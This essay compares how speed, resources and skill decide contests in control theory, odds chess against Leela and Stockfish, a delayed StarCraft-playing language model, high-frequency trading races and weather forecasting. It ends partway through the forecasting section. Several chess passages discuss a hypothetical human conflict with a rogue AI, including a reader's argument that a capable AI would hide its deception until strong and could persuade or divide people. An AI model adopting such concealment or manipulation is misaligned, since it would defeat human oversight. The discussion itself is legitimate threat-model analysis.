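Real controllers have limited strength. Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, stressed that a controller with limited force cannot rescue an unstable system from every starting point. A simple example shows how much delay adds to the problem. Let $x$ be the distance from the target, let it grow at rate $a$, and let the controller push back with a force $u$ of at most $U$:

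$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax - u, \qquad |u| \le U$$

At distance $x$ the drift is $ax$, and the controller can push back with a force of at most $U$. With no delay, it can recover from any distance below $U/a$, because there its full force exceeds the drift. Beyond $U/a$ the system escapes even if the controller pushes at full force.

Now suppose that the push begins only after a delay of $T$ seconds. In that time $x$ grows to $xe^{aT}$, which must still be below $U/a$. The controller can therefore recover only if it starts from

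$$x < \frac{U}{a}\,e^{-aT}$$

For $a = 1$ per second, the limits are:

| Delay (seconds) | Limit with U = 2 | Limit with U = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.07 | 1.86 | 3.73 |
| 0.007 | 1.99 | 3.97 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

With $U = 2$, the first tenfold gain in speed adds 0.87 to the limit and the second adds 0.12. Any further gains in speed add less than 0.02 in total. Doubling the force doubles the limit at every delay. For the slowest controller, doubling the force raises the limit as much as reacting a hundred times faster does.

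These proportions depend on how the delay compares with the time the drift takes to double, which is $0.69/a$ seconds. Suppose the drift rate is 10 per second and $U$ is 20, so that the limit without delay is still 2. A controller with a delay of 0.7 seconds can then recover only from distances below 0.002. Cutting the delay to 0.07 seconds raises the limit to 0.99, more than 500 times higher, while doubling the force would raise it only to 0.004. More speed therefore helps an agent a lot if its delay is many doubling times long, as it can be for traders when prices move within microseconds, but very little if its delay is already much shorter than the doubling time.

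$T$ is the total delay, including the time to sense the problem and to start the push. If thinking takes 0.5 of the 0.7 seconds in the original example, an agent that thought instantly would still have a delay of 0.2 seconds and a limit of 1.64.

Balancing a stick on one's hand is a real example of the same problem. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show that however the brain uses what a person sees, some pattern of visual errors will make the stick move by at least $e^{p\tau}$ times the error. Here $p$ is the rate at which the stick falls away from upright and $\tau$ is the person's delay, about 0.3 seconds. The factor is about 2.6 for a light stick 1.5 metres long and about 6.5 for one a quarter as long, which falls faster.

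Where the person looks also matters. By Leong and Doyle's formula, watching a point half a metre above the hand instead of a metre above it multiplies the minimum error for the longer stick by 5.8, while removing the delay would only divide it by 2.6. A person with the delay who watches the higher point therefore has a lower minimum error than a person with no delay who watches the lower one.

Stein (2003) describes several such limits in the X-29, an American research plane with forward-swept wings. At some speeds the plane was so unstable that flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. Its computers could follow signals reliably up to 30 to 40 radians (5 or 6 cycles) per second, but its body began to bend at about 40 radians per second, and the hydraulics that moved its control surfaces were reliable only up to about 70. Faster computers alone would therefore have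 helped little. Several design teams failed to find a controller that met the usual military safety margins, and the plane flew under a special exemption.

### New actions and opponents

In all these examples the system drifts or receives random shocks, but nobody is trying to defeat the controller. An opponent who pushes the other way with force $W$ lowers the limit in the drift example to

$$x < \frac{U}{a}\,e^{-aT} - \frac{W}{a}$$

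With $a = 1$, $U = 2$ and $W = 1$, a controller with a delay of 0.7 seconds cannot be sure of holding the system even if it starts exactly on target. With a delay of 0.07 seconds, it can be sure of holding the system from a starting distance of up to 0.86, and with 0.007 seconds, up to 0.99. So a modest opponent can make the first tenfold cut in delay decisive. If the opponent is as strong as the controller, no gain in speed is enough. *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators* (2023) studies a similar problem for machines such as spacecraft when some thrusters no longer respond to commands. It shows that the controller may be unable to cancel the effect of some unwanted thrusts once the delay has passed.

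This opponent is still simple, with a fixed strength and no new kinds of disturbance. A real opponent may study the controller's responses and look for a disturbance that none of them can counter, which adds rows to Ashby's table. Empowerment has a similar gap. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the usual formula for one agent does not extend directly to several agents that affect each other.

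The models also assume that the agent's possible actions are fixed. Ashby takes the table as given and calls it "the hard external world". He points out that no new device could overthrow his law, because it is a fact about how one can arrange outcomes in a table. But a new device could give the regulator another column, meaning another possible action. In the drift example, a controller that designed itself a stronger motor would raise $U$.

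An agent that thinks faster may be the first to invent a new response, which is probably the best reason to think that fast thought could be worth more than the formulas suggest. A mind confined to a computer would still need some way to use that response, and an opponent can invent new disturbances. If the agent doubles its responses from 3 to 6 while the 12 disturbances stay the same, the minimum number of outcomes falls from 4 to 2. If the opponent also finds 12 new disturbances, the minimum returns to 4.

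## Chess: thinking time against missing pieces

The rules of chess fix what every piece can do, so neither player can add new options. Both players see the whole board, and nobody can overrule a checkmate. This makes chess convenient for comparing speed, resources and skill, because an experimenter can change one without changing the others. Giving a program twice as long per move has the same effect as running it on a computer twice as fast. Taking away a piece removes a resource, along with every move that piece could have made. Replacing the player with a better one changes the skill.

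Chess players measure results in Elo points, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is $D$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64%, and a player rated 400 points above is expected to score 91%. A master's rating is about 2200, a grandmaster's is usually 2500 or more, and the best human players reach about 2850. Stockfish 14, a leading chess program of 2021, was rated about 3550. Stockfish's developers warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare, and that measuring small differences between top programs takes tens of thousands of games.

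In an odds game, the stronger player starts with a piece missing, such as the queen in "queen odds". Parents use odds to make games with their children interesting. The handicap that makes a match even shows how much skill a piece can replace.

### Doubling the thinking time

In 2021 the chess-engine site Rebel matched each of eleven engines against a copy of itself that had twice as long to think. The table shows how many Elo points five of them gained from the extra time, starting from an average of one second a move.

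| Engine | Rating (approx.) | 1 to 2 s | 2 to 4 s | 4 to 8 s | 8 to 16 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

When Stockfish 14 had sixteen times as long to think as its copy, it scored 67%, a lead of about 120 Elo points. Fruit, a much weaker engine, gained that much from a single doubling. Most of the engines gained less from later doublings than from the first, and the strongest gained least. There were exceptions, such as Zevra, which was weaker than Fruit but gained less. Stockfish's gain per doubling fell to 15 points and then rose to 24, but this may well be noise, because Rebel's matches averaged well under a thousand games each. A study of computing power in five fields found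 that chess engines gained 242 points per tenfold increase, or about 73 per doubling, which is between the gains for Stockfish 14 and Fruit.

Draws explain much of the difference. When Stockfish 14 played at one second against two, 84% of the games were drawn. Judging from the score, the copy with more time won about 13% of the games and lost between 2% and 3%, or about five wins per loss. Fruit drew only 39% of its games. Its copy with more time won 48% and lost 13%, which is fewer than four wins per loss. Among games with a winner, extra time therefore helped Stockfish at least as much as Fruit, but far fewer of Stockfish's games had a winner.

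Perfect play from the starting position probably leads to a draw. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* reports that the vast majority of games between engines are drawn, and that the deeper players analysed doubtful openings, the more often they found a defence for Black. More thinking time cannot beat an opponent that never makes a losing mistake. But people have been too quick to announce that engines had reached this point. Rebel cites a prediction from the 1990s that all games would be drawn once the top engines looked 14 half-moves ahead. Stockfish 14 looks about 29 half-moves ahead on one processor core and about 37 on 20 cores, but in Rebel's rating lists it drew 39% of its games on one core and 61% on 20.

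Skill can also make some searching unnecessary, because an engine that immediately recognises a bad position doesn't need to search further to rule it out. Stockfish 14 uses a small neural network to judge positions, while Stockfish 11 used rules written by people. Stockfish 11 gained about twice as much as Stockfish 14 from the first two doublings of thinking time, and more than Koivisto, an engine about 100 points weaker. Rebel suggests that for the top engines, better judgement of positions may now matter more than better search.

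Skill mattered far more than thinking time over the range that Rebel tested. Fruit was about 1,000 points behind Stockfish 14. It gained an average of 118 points each time its thinking time doubled, so it would need about 360 times as long per move to catch up. The true figure is probably higher, because matches between copies of the same engine tend to exaggerate how much extra time helps against other opponents.

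### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tested how much extra material makes up for a huge difference in skill. With a rating of about 1100, titotal has an expected score of about one in 1.3 million in a normal game against Stockfish 14. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten.

To win, titotal left nothing undefended and swapped pieces at every opportunity. On the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so titotal began with 39 points against 30. Once both sides had swapped off their knights and bishops, the count was 27 against 18, which raised titotal's advantage from 30% to 50%. Stockfish also had fewer pieces left to set traps with. It normally had one second to calculate each move, but titotal still won easily after giving it longer.

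When Stockfish started without its two bishops, titotal lost two games and won two. When Stockfish started without one rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw, and played about 30 more before winning one. A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but it starts in a corner and is most useful late in the game. In the opening, titotal could do little with the extra rook, and Stockfish usually won back most of the advantage before the rook came into play.

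A piece is also worth more to a better player. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 Elo points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will probably lose a piece by accident anyway.

titotal uses the experiment to argue about a possible conflict between people and AI. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity in such a conflict to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and said there was no point in going into the details because the amateur cannot expect to win. titotal answers that an amateur can beat Stockfish, which is better than any grandmaster, with an extra queen. However intelligent an agent is, titotal argues, some disadvantage in resources will be too large for it. If people discovered a rogue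 AI early, while it still relied on them for electricity and computers, its disadvantage might be that large. A less intelligent AI under human control might then defeat a more intelligent one that was not. titotal admits that the games tell us very little about what would count as a queen in a real conflict.

The general claim seems right, but the games are weak evidence about how large the disadvantage has to be, because Stockfish is bad at playing without a queen. It searches for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Against such an opponent, a side without its queen loses whatever it plays, so the search does little to favor moves that would confuse an amateur. Strong players who give odds look for those moves. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, and that the side giving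 odds often has to sacrifice a couple of extra pawns to do it.

### An engine trained to play with pieces missing

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a free engine whose neural network learned chess mainly by playing against itself. It was not good at odds games at first. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the ordinary networks got worse quickly as more pieces were missing, and that a network without its bishops seemed to play as if they were still on the board. Other engines had also struggled. *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) lists four matches between 2020 and 2022 in which grandmasters beat versions of the engine Komodo at knight odds.

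Leela's developers then trained networks specifically for odds. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the first, which learned from games at knight odds against an engine that imitated strong human players. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (Kaufman), another developer explains that the two sides never swap colours in training. The network therefore learns how to play one colour with a piece missing and how people play the other, and its search can look for moves that people are likely to miss. Kaufman says each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games.

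Two matches at knight odds show the difference the specialised network makes. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara played an ordinary Leela network set to treat its opponent as weaker. In December Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, played the specialised network. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the scores for the games in which the human had three minutes plus two seconds a move. Navara won four, drew one and lost one, while Liang won none, drew four and lost six. The samples are small and the players are different, but the drop in the human's share of the points from 75% to 20% is unlikely to be luck.

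The next improvement was to the search. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, gives the win rates of two methods at queen odds against the same fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Standard search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The standard method improves its prediction of the opponent's replies as it searches. After enough searching it finds the answer to every trap, so it plays something safer. Search-contempt stops improving the predicted replies after looking at a position a set number of times, and from then on picks replies in the proportions it had reached. The simulated opponent therefore keeps making mistakes while Leela searches deeper for its own moves.

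With the same pieces missing and the same opponent, 25 times as much computation made the standard method worse and the new search much better. In Rebel's matches, extra time always helped, even if only a little, because each engine's opponent chose moves the same way it did. At queen odds, the standard method spent its extra time planning against a far better opponent than the one it faced. Joshi reports that the new search gained Leela's odds programs about 150 Elo points against people online.

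Some of Leela's advantage comes from a simple policy of avoiding exchanges, the opposite of titotal's. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, points out that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4 against any opponent.

### Giving people more time

In almost all its games against people, Leela stopped after searching a set number of positions and moved within a second or two. A longer time limit therefore helps only the human. Faster hardware doesn't explain Leela's improvement. The version that lost to Navara ran on four graphics cards, while a version that did well in Jerusalem in 2025 ran mostly on one card in a home computer and played up to 12 games at once.

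The Jerusalem match, on 29 November, is the best test so far of a missing rook against people with plenty of time. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela, playing without one rook, won 18 of 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. A player rated 2321 with all the pieces would be expected to score the same. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some lost with 90 to 92%.

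In blitz games of three minutes plus two seconds a move, also at rook odds, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against some of the world's top 50 players, a performance rating of 2909. That is about 600 points higher than in the slower games, which roughly measures how much the extra time helped the humans. In a game of 60 moves, the slower limit gives each player about two hours instead of five minutes, or 24 times as long. The humans therefore gained about 130 points per doubling of time, slightly more than Fruit did.

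But the two sets of opponents were very different. Leela's performance in Jerusalem rose with the strength of its opponents, partly because it tends to allow an early draw by repetition if the opening goes badly, and weaker players accept the draw. Against the stronger part of the field, with ratings of 2150 and above, Leela performed at 2417. With this figure, the gap shrinks to about 500 points, the usual estimate for ordinary chess. The field was also young, and young players are often better than their ratings.

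Even 500 points is much more than the difference between some handicaps. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games a human needs a rating of about 2400 for an even match with Leela at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds, so taking away a rook instead of a knight is worth only about 200 points. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost to Leela in 2025 by 14 to 2 at knight odds and by 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds. The difference between those results is also about 200 points, although Leela had a better graphics card for the second match and Nakamura moved first in more than half the games.

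Results against the chess engine Leela at knight odds, where it starts without one of its knights, show how much thinking time matters. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, played it eight times at a time control of an hour plus 30 seconds a move. He won two games, lost one and drew five, while Leela took between 1 and 1.5 seconds a move (Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). Within days Fabiano Caruana, a much stronger player who was then second in the world rankings, lost 8.5 to 0.5 at the same odds in nine blitz games, which gave him far less time than Benjamin had.

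The most extreme public test was at "queen for knight" odds, where Leela plays without its queen and the human without a knight. In March 2026 Leela's team offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat it over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that with three minutes for the whole game, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move, but only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong had a winning score, by 20 to 14. Leela used one or two seconds a move and a network trained for rook odds, because nobody had trained one for this handicap. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so human players had to avoid mistakes through a long game with little time left.

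In the discussion *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz results prove nothing, since anyone can make a silly mistake at that speed. Kaufman, who runs Leela's odds programs, replied that strong players won't play long games for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He expected Leela's rating to be several hundred points lower at long time limits. Whittington has a point, because these games measure how well people use an extra queen in a hurry, and the same people would do much better with an hour.

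Leela's odds programs had played over a million games on the chess site Lichess by December 2025, but the online record probably makes them look stronger than they are. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of these games, suggests that people stop playing or move to a harder handicap once they start winning regularly, while people who lose keep trying. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than they would against a person. One reader added that players may resign early because the games don't affect anybody's rating. The Jerusalem match avoided some of these problems by offering prize money and bringing the players together.

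### When the game does not wait

In chess, the position stays the same while a player thinks. In StarCraft II, a war game, both sides gather minerals, build bases and train armies at the same time, and play continues whether or not a player is ready. An experimenter used the game to find out how much a player could slow down before losing.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI language model, played against the game's built-in opponent at the easiest setting. It read written summaries of the game and replied with a list of orders, taking about 6 seconds per reply. The experimenter added delays without changing the model.

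| Total time per reply (seconds) | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 10 |
| 18 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 |
| 31 | 2 |
| 37 | 0 |

The model lost one game in ten when it took three times as long, and every game when it took six times as long. As in the drift example from control theory, a slightly longer delay can make recovery impossible. In one game, the model's army was made up entirely of 32 workers. It had 12,120 unspent minerals and a reasonable list of things to build, but the attack moved faster than it could give orders.

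Even the normal speed was a handicap against better opponents. The same model had won about half its games against a much harder built-in opponent when the game paused for each reply, but it won none when the game ran continuously.

With ten games at each speed, the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. The model had also never practised playing slowly. A player who expected long delays could build defences that fire without orders and put more effort into its economy, so a skilled slow player would probably survive longer than this one did. Training under a handicap has helped the chess engine Leela considerably, but nobody has yet trained a StarCraft player to play at a reduced speed.

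### What the board leaves out

A chess player who starts without a queen cannot wait, gain allies or pretend to be harmless until they have another. A pawn can become a queen by crossing the board, but the opponent sees every move. Because an AI might not face these limits, one of titotal's readers objected to the assumption that people would discover a rogue AI early. The reader argued that detecting deception is also a contest of intelligence, and that a capable AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest.

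titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict. Chess pieces never change sides, but people can be bribed, persuaded or divided against one another. Other differences favour the side with more resources. A chess player cannot call in allies or bring new pieces from outside, while governments that discovered a dangerous system could send more people, use other AI systems against it or cut off its electricity. Which group of differences matters more would depend on when the conflict became open and on what the AI could already reach by then.

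The number of available moves also matters. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela without its bishops and knights after about nine attempts. The reader swapped pieces until Leela had only a few possible moves, then checked that each was safe. The reader expected to lose if Leela had two more pieces, because there would be too many possibilities to check. Swapping works in chess because captured pieces don't come back. People who tried to limit an AI system in the same way would also have to stop it from acquiring new tools.

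## Stock exchanges: trading a few microseconds faster

Unlike a chess position, a share price can change while a trader is deciding what to do. On most stock exchanges, a trader who reacts a few microseconds (millionths of a second) before a rival can take a trade the rival also wanted. High-frequency trading firms, which use computers to send and cancel orders at this pace, have spent heavily to gain such leads. A trader's delay matters relative to that of its nearest rival, whereas the control-theory formula compared an agent's delay with how fast its problem grew.

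### How the first message wins

Most exchanges use a continuous limit order book. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell shares at a stated price or better, and the book lists the offers that nobody has taken yet. When a new order matches an offer in the book, the trade happens immediately at the older offer's price. If several traders want the same offer, it goes to the one whose message the exchange processes first.

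Suppose a market maker, a firm that offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference, has 200 shares on offer at £10.01. The price of a related contract jumps in another market, and every firm watching can tell that the shares are now worth £10.02. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, while three other firms send orders to buy at £10.01. The exchange queues the four messages and handles them one at a time. If the cancellation comes first, the three buyers get nothing, but if a buy order comes first, its sender gets the shares for £2 less than they are worth and the other three messages fail. Economists call buying at an outdated price in this way latency arbitrage, and traders call it sniping.

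If all four firms are equally fast, each comes first one time in four, so the market maker loses the race three times in four. With $N$ equally fast firms, it loses with probability $(N-1)/N$. The winner doesn't need to know anything that the losers don't. Market makers cover their losses from these races by widening the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices, so other investors pay for them.

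### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data leave out the losers of these races, because a failed order never changes the order book. To include them, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the 350 largest listed companies, including the replies that told traders they were too late. Britain's financial regulator required the exchange to hand over this record, which contains about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015. A clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network timed each message as it arrived.

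Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two traders went after the same offer, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second trader could not have been reacting to the first. Each stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, there would have been fewer than four a day.

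The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, about the time light takes to travel one or two kilometres through glass fibre. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the first losing one, because the time the exchange's computers take to pass messages on varies slightly. Races in a typical FTSE 100 stock took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of the value traded. Across all 350 companies, races accounted for between 10% and 44% of the value traded, depending on how broadly a race is defined.

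Six firms won 82% of the races and also suffered more than 80% of the losses. The second most successful firm won 18% of races and lost 27%. So being among the fastest let a firm compete, but didn't ensure that it won any particular race. The six also did about 80% of the buying and selling against existing offers in races, while other firms had posted 58% of the offers taken.

The average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues use a regression on trading volume to estimate that races were worth about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. That is a large extrapolation from nine weeks of data on one exchange, and it ignores differences in how other exchanges work. It also leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. Races cost an ordinary investor only about 42p for every £10,000 traded, but removing that cost would cut the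 market's cost of trading by an estimated 17%.

During a race, a trading program can do little more than apply a rule that somebody prepared earlier. The fastest firms in London could respond to an update from the exchange in about 29 microseconds, while Celeris-1, the fastest language model in Artificial Analysis' autumn 2026 figures, takes about 600 microseconds to produce one token. Most of the skill goes into choosing beforehand which signals should trigger an order.

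Other kinds of trading depend more on skill in prediction. Robert Mercer, a former head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, said that his firm was right 50.75% of the time and that one could make billions that way. A firm like Renaissance relies on making a huge number of trades. Winning a race, by contrast, brings a small but fairly safe profit. In London, the winner had at least broken even a second later in about 80% of races.

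### An auction every tenth of a second

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then match them all at a single price. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that arriving earlier within the interval gives a trader no priority. If there are too few shares for everyone at the auction price, traders receive them in proportion to their orders.

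To see how much a small lead is worth under this rule, suppose that each auction lasts $L$ seconds and one trader is always $d$ seconds ahead of another. Both react to the same news. The faster trader's order arrives $t$ seconds after the auction opens, and the slower trader's arrives at $t+d$. They end up in different auctions only if the first auction closes between the two arrivals, which means that $t$ must fall in the last $d$ seconds of the interval. If the news is equally likely to come at any moment, the chance of this is

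$$P(\text{the lead matters}) = \frac{d}{L}$$

for $d \le L$. With $L$ at 100 milliseconds and $d$ at one microsecond, the lead matters for one arrival of news in 100,000. The London Stock Exchange had about 71,000 races a day across all 350 companies. If the same news arrived under batch auctions, a one-microsecond lead would affect less than one of those contests a day.

| Lead | 2-millisecond auction | 100-millisecond auction | 5-second auction |
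|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 10 microseconds | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 millisecond | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 |

The larger the faster trader's lead, the longer an auction must be to offset it. *Libra* (2019), a paper about fair order matching, calculates the slower trader's chances by assuming that two traders in the same auction are equally likely to get the trade. If the faster trader has a one-millisecond lead and the auction lasts two milliseconds, the slower trader gets the trade only a quarter of the time. The drawback of longer auctions is that prices go out of date between them.

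In the example with the £10.01 offer, the market maker would normally have time to cancel the offer before the auction closed. If it didn't, the three buyers would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards £10.02. A firm that calculates faster might still benefit, since it could use the 100 milliseconds to estimate the shares' value better, but a shorter cable would hardly help it.

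### Rain between Chicago and New York

Bad weather has tested what happens when the fastest traders slow down. News often affects prices first in Chicago, where traders buy and sell futures (contracts tied to the later price of something, such as a share index). They then race to trade related funds on exchanges near New York. From late 2010, a few firms sent signals between the two areas by microwave, which travels faster through air than light does through fibre-optic cable. By 2016 the operators of these networks advertised round trips about 30% faster than cable. Heavy rain or snow disrupts the signal, so the firms have to use cable like everybody else or stop trading.

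Shkilko and Sokolov (2016), in *Every cloud has a silver lining*, compared records from 83 weather stations along the route with trading in 100 funds in 2011 and 2012. They measured "price impact", which is how far prices moved in the direction of a trade over the next 15 seconds. It shows roughly how much market makers lose to people who react or learn sooner. In roughly the wettest tenth of 15-minute periods, price impact fell by about 7%, and trading costs and the number of trades also fell. To check whether bad weather had affected trading through traders' moods, they repeated the analysis using only rain in Ohio, which the signals cross but where few financial firms work, and the results held.

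In the winter of 2012–13, one network operator began selling microwave price updates to anyone who paid a modest subscription, and others soon followed. After that, rain no longer had a measurable effect on trading costs. The signals were at least as fast as before, but they were no longer exclusive to a few firms. Those firms' earlier lead had depended on access as well as technology, because the US communications regulator had limited the number of network licences.

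### Exchanges that changed their rules

In March 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from holding an auction every five seconds to continuous trading, the opposite of the change that Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared 100 large Taiwanese companies with similar Korean ones before and after the switch. Price impact rose by 36%, as the theory of sniping predicts. Market makers' other costs and profits combined fell by 11%, so the total cost of trading rose by only 5%. For less heavily traded shares, the two effects cancelled out.

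Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same switch, reporting that spreads narrowed and the number of shares on offer more than doubled. Citadel Securities is a trading firm with a stake in the matter. The switch also coincided with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which disturbed markets everywhere. The finding that costs rose slightly probably deserves more weight, because the comparison with Korea allows for at least some of that disturbance, but one switch at such an unusual time can't settle the question.

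Evidence from Europe is less favourable to auctions. Several European exchanges run auctions alongside continuous trading, and traders used them more after regulators restricted "dark" trading, in which traders can't see each other's offers. *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions* (Zhang and Ibikunle, 2023) links the growth of auctions to lower liquidity, which makes it harder to trade cheaply, and to prices that reflected information less well. It also found that market makers lost less to better-informed or faster traders. Some of the harm may have come from splitting traders between auctions and continuous markets, so an exchange that moved all its trading to auctions might have different results.

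Other exchanges kept continuous trading but added a short delay, called a speed bump. If every message waits equally long, the messages stay in the same order and the same firm wins, so a delay can stop sniping only if something is exempt from it. The US exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds but, as Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023) point out in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, exempts changes to "pegged" orders, whose prices follow the best price in the wider market. IEX can therefore update an outdated pegged order while the sniper's message is still waiting.

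Small differences in how a delay is designed seem to matter a lot. Zhu found in *Essays on the U.S. Equity Speed Bump and National Market System* that trading conditions improved across the US market when IEX's delay became part of the national system, but that a very similar delay at the exchange NYSE American made little difference.

Eurex, a German exchange, delays only the orders that try to take an existing offer. After it introduced this rule for share options, spreads narrowed where it competed with Euronext, another exchange, and more contracts were on offer. In a laboratory experiment that Aramian and Comerton-Forde describe, participants spent 20% less on speed when market makers could cancel without delay. A delay that applied equally to everyone did not change their spending.

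Aquis, a European exchange, went further in 2016 and banned firms that trade with their own money from taking existing offers. Spreads on Aquis fell by 11%. A banned firm could not get round this rule by being faster, because it no longer had permission to make the trade.

Aramian and Comerton-Forde conclude that speed bumps help the exchanges that use them, but that the effect on whole markets is unclear. Most of these exchanges are small, and some changed their fees when they introduced the speed bumps. The evidence that trading rules can reduce sniping is fairly strong, because even the studies that count against auctions found this effect. The evidence that reform makes trading cheaper for investors overall is weaker.

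Exchanges have a reason to keep the races going. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites work by Budish and others which found that exchanges make money by selling speed, so they don't adopt batch auctions. Continuous trading also brings in business. The Taiwan Monthly's *Future work plans of the TWSE* (2021), published by the Taiwanese exchange, reports that the number of orders rose by nearly 50% after the exchange switched to continuous trading.

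### Permission to trade

A fast program on a home computer could not enter any of these races. Exchanges accept orders only from their members and from customers who trade through a member. A clearing house, which guarantees that both sides of a trade will pay, requires its members to deposit money to cover possible losses. Since 2011, US regulators have also required brokers to check orders against credit and capital limits before the orders reach an exchange.

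To win races, a firm also needs its computers in or next to the exchange's building, a direct feed of the exchange's data and fast links to other markets. Some firms have rented space on rooftops near exchanges. At the rates Aquilina and colleagues measured, all the races on the London Stock Exchange were worth about £132,000 a day. A firm that won a fifth of them would have made around £26,000 a day, or £6 million to £7 million a year, before paying for its computers, space, data feed and links. That sum can support a company that already has the equipment and staff, but it would not be much for one that had to build a network first.

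US exchanges can cancel even completed trades if the prices were clearly mistaken. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the fall. If the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all US shares normally halts for 15 minutes, and if it falls 20%, trading ends for the day. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in a single company's shares for up to ten business days. It also decides which rules an exchange may adopt. In 2020 it refused to let the exchange Cboe EDGA add a four-millisecond delay that would have exempted market makers' cancellations, partly because it considered the plan discriminatory.

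An exchange's power to cancel trades doesn't protect a fast firm from its own mistakes. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, one of the largest US trading firms, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the roughly 150 affected stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, and outside investors had to rescue it within days. Its computers had worked at full speed with full access to the market, and a slower firm would have had more time to notice the error.

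## Weather forecasting: more computing against more observation

Weather forecasters, unlike traders, don't have to react before their rivals do. The atmosphere doesn't adapt to forecasts, and a forecast only has to be ready before the weather arrives. Forecasters have invested in both larger computers and better observations for about seventy years, so the field is a good place to compare the benefits of computing and observation.

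A conventional forecast begins with an "analysis", an estimate of the present state of the whole atmosphere. Weather services build it from observations by satellites, balloons, ships, aircraft and more than 10,000 surface stations. A computer model then divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate the conditions in each box a few minutes later, repeating this until it reaches the forecast day. Smaller boxes capture mountains and storms better, but halving their length, width and height means eight times as many boxes. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the leading forecasting centre, reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016.

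### What ten times the computing achieved

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected decades of records from five fields. For each field they fitted a straight line,

$$Y = a + b\,\log_{10} C$$

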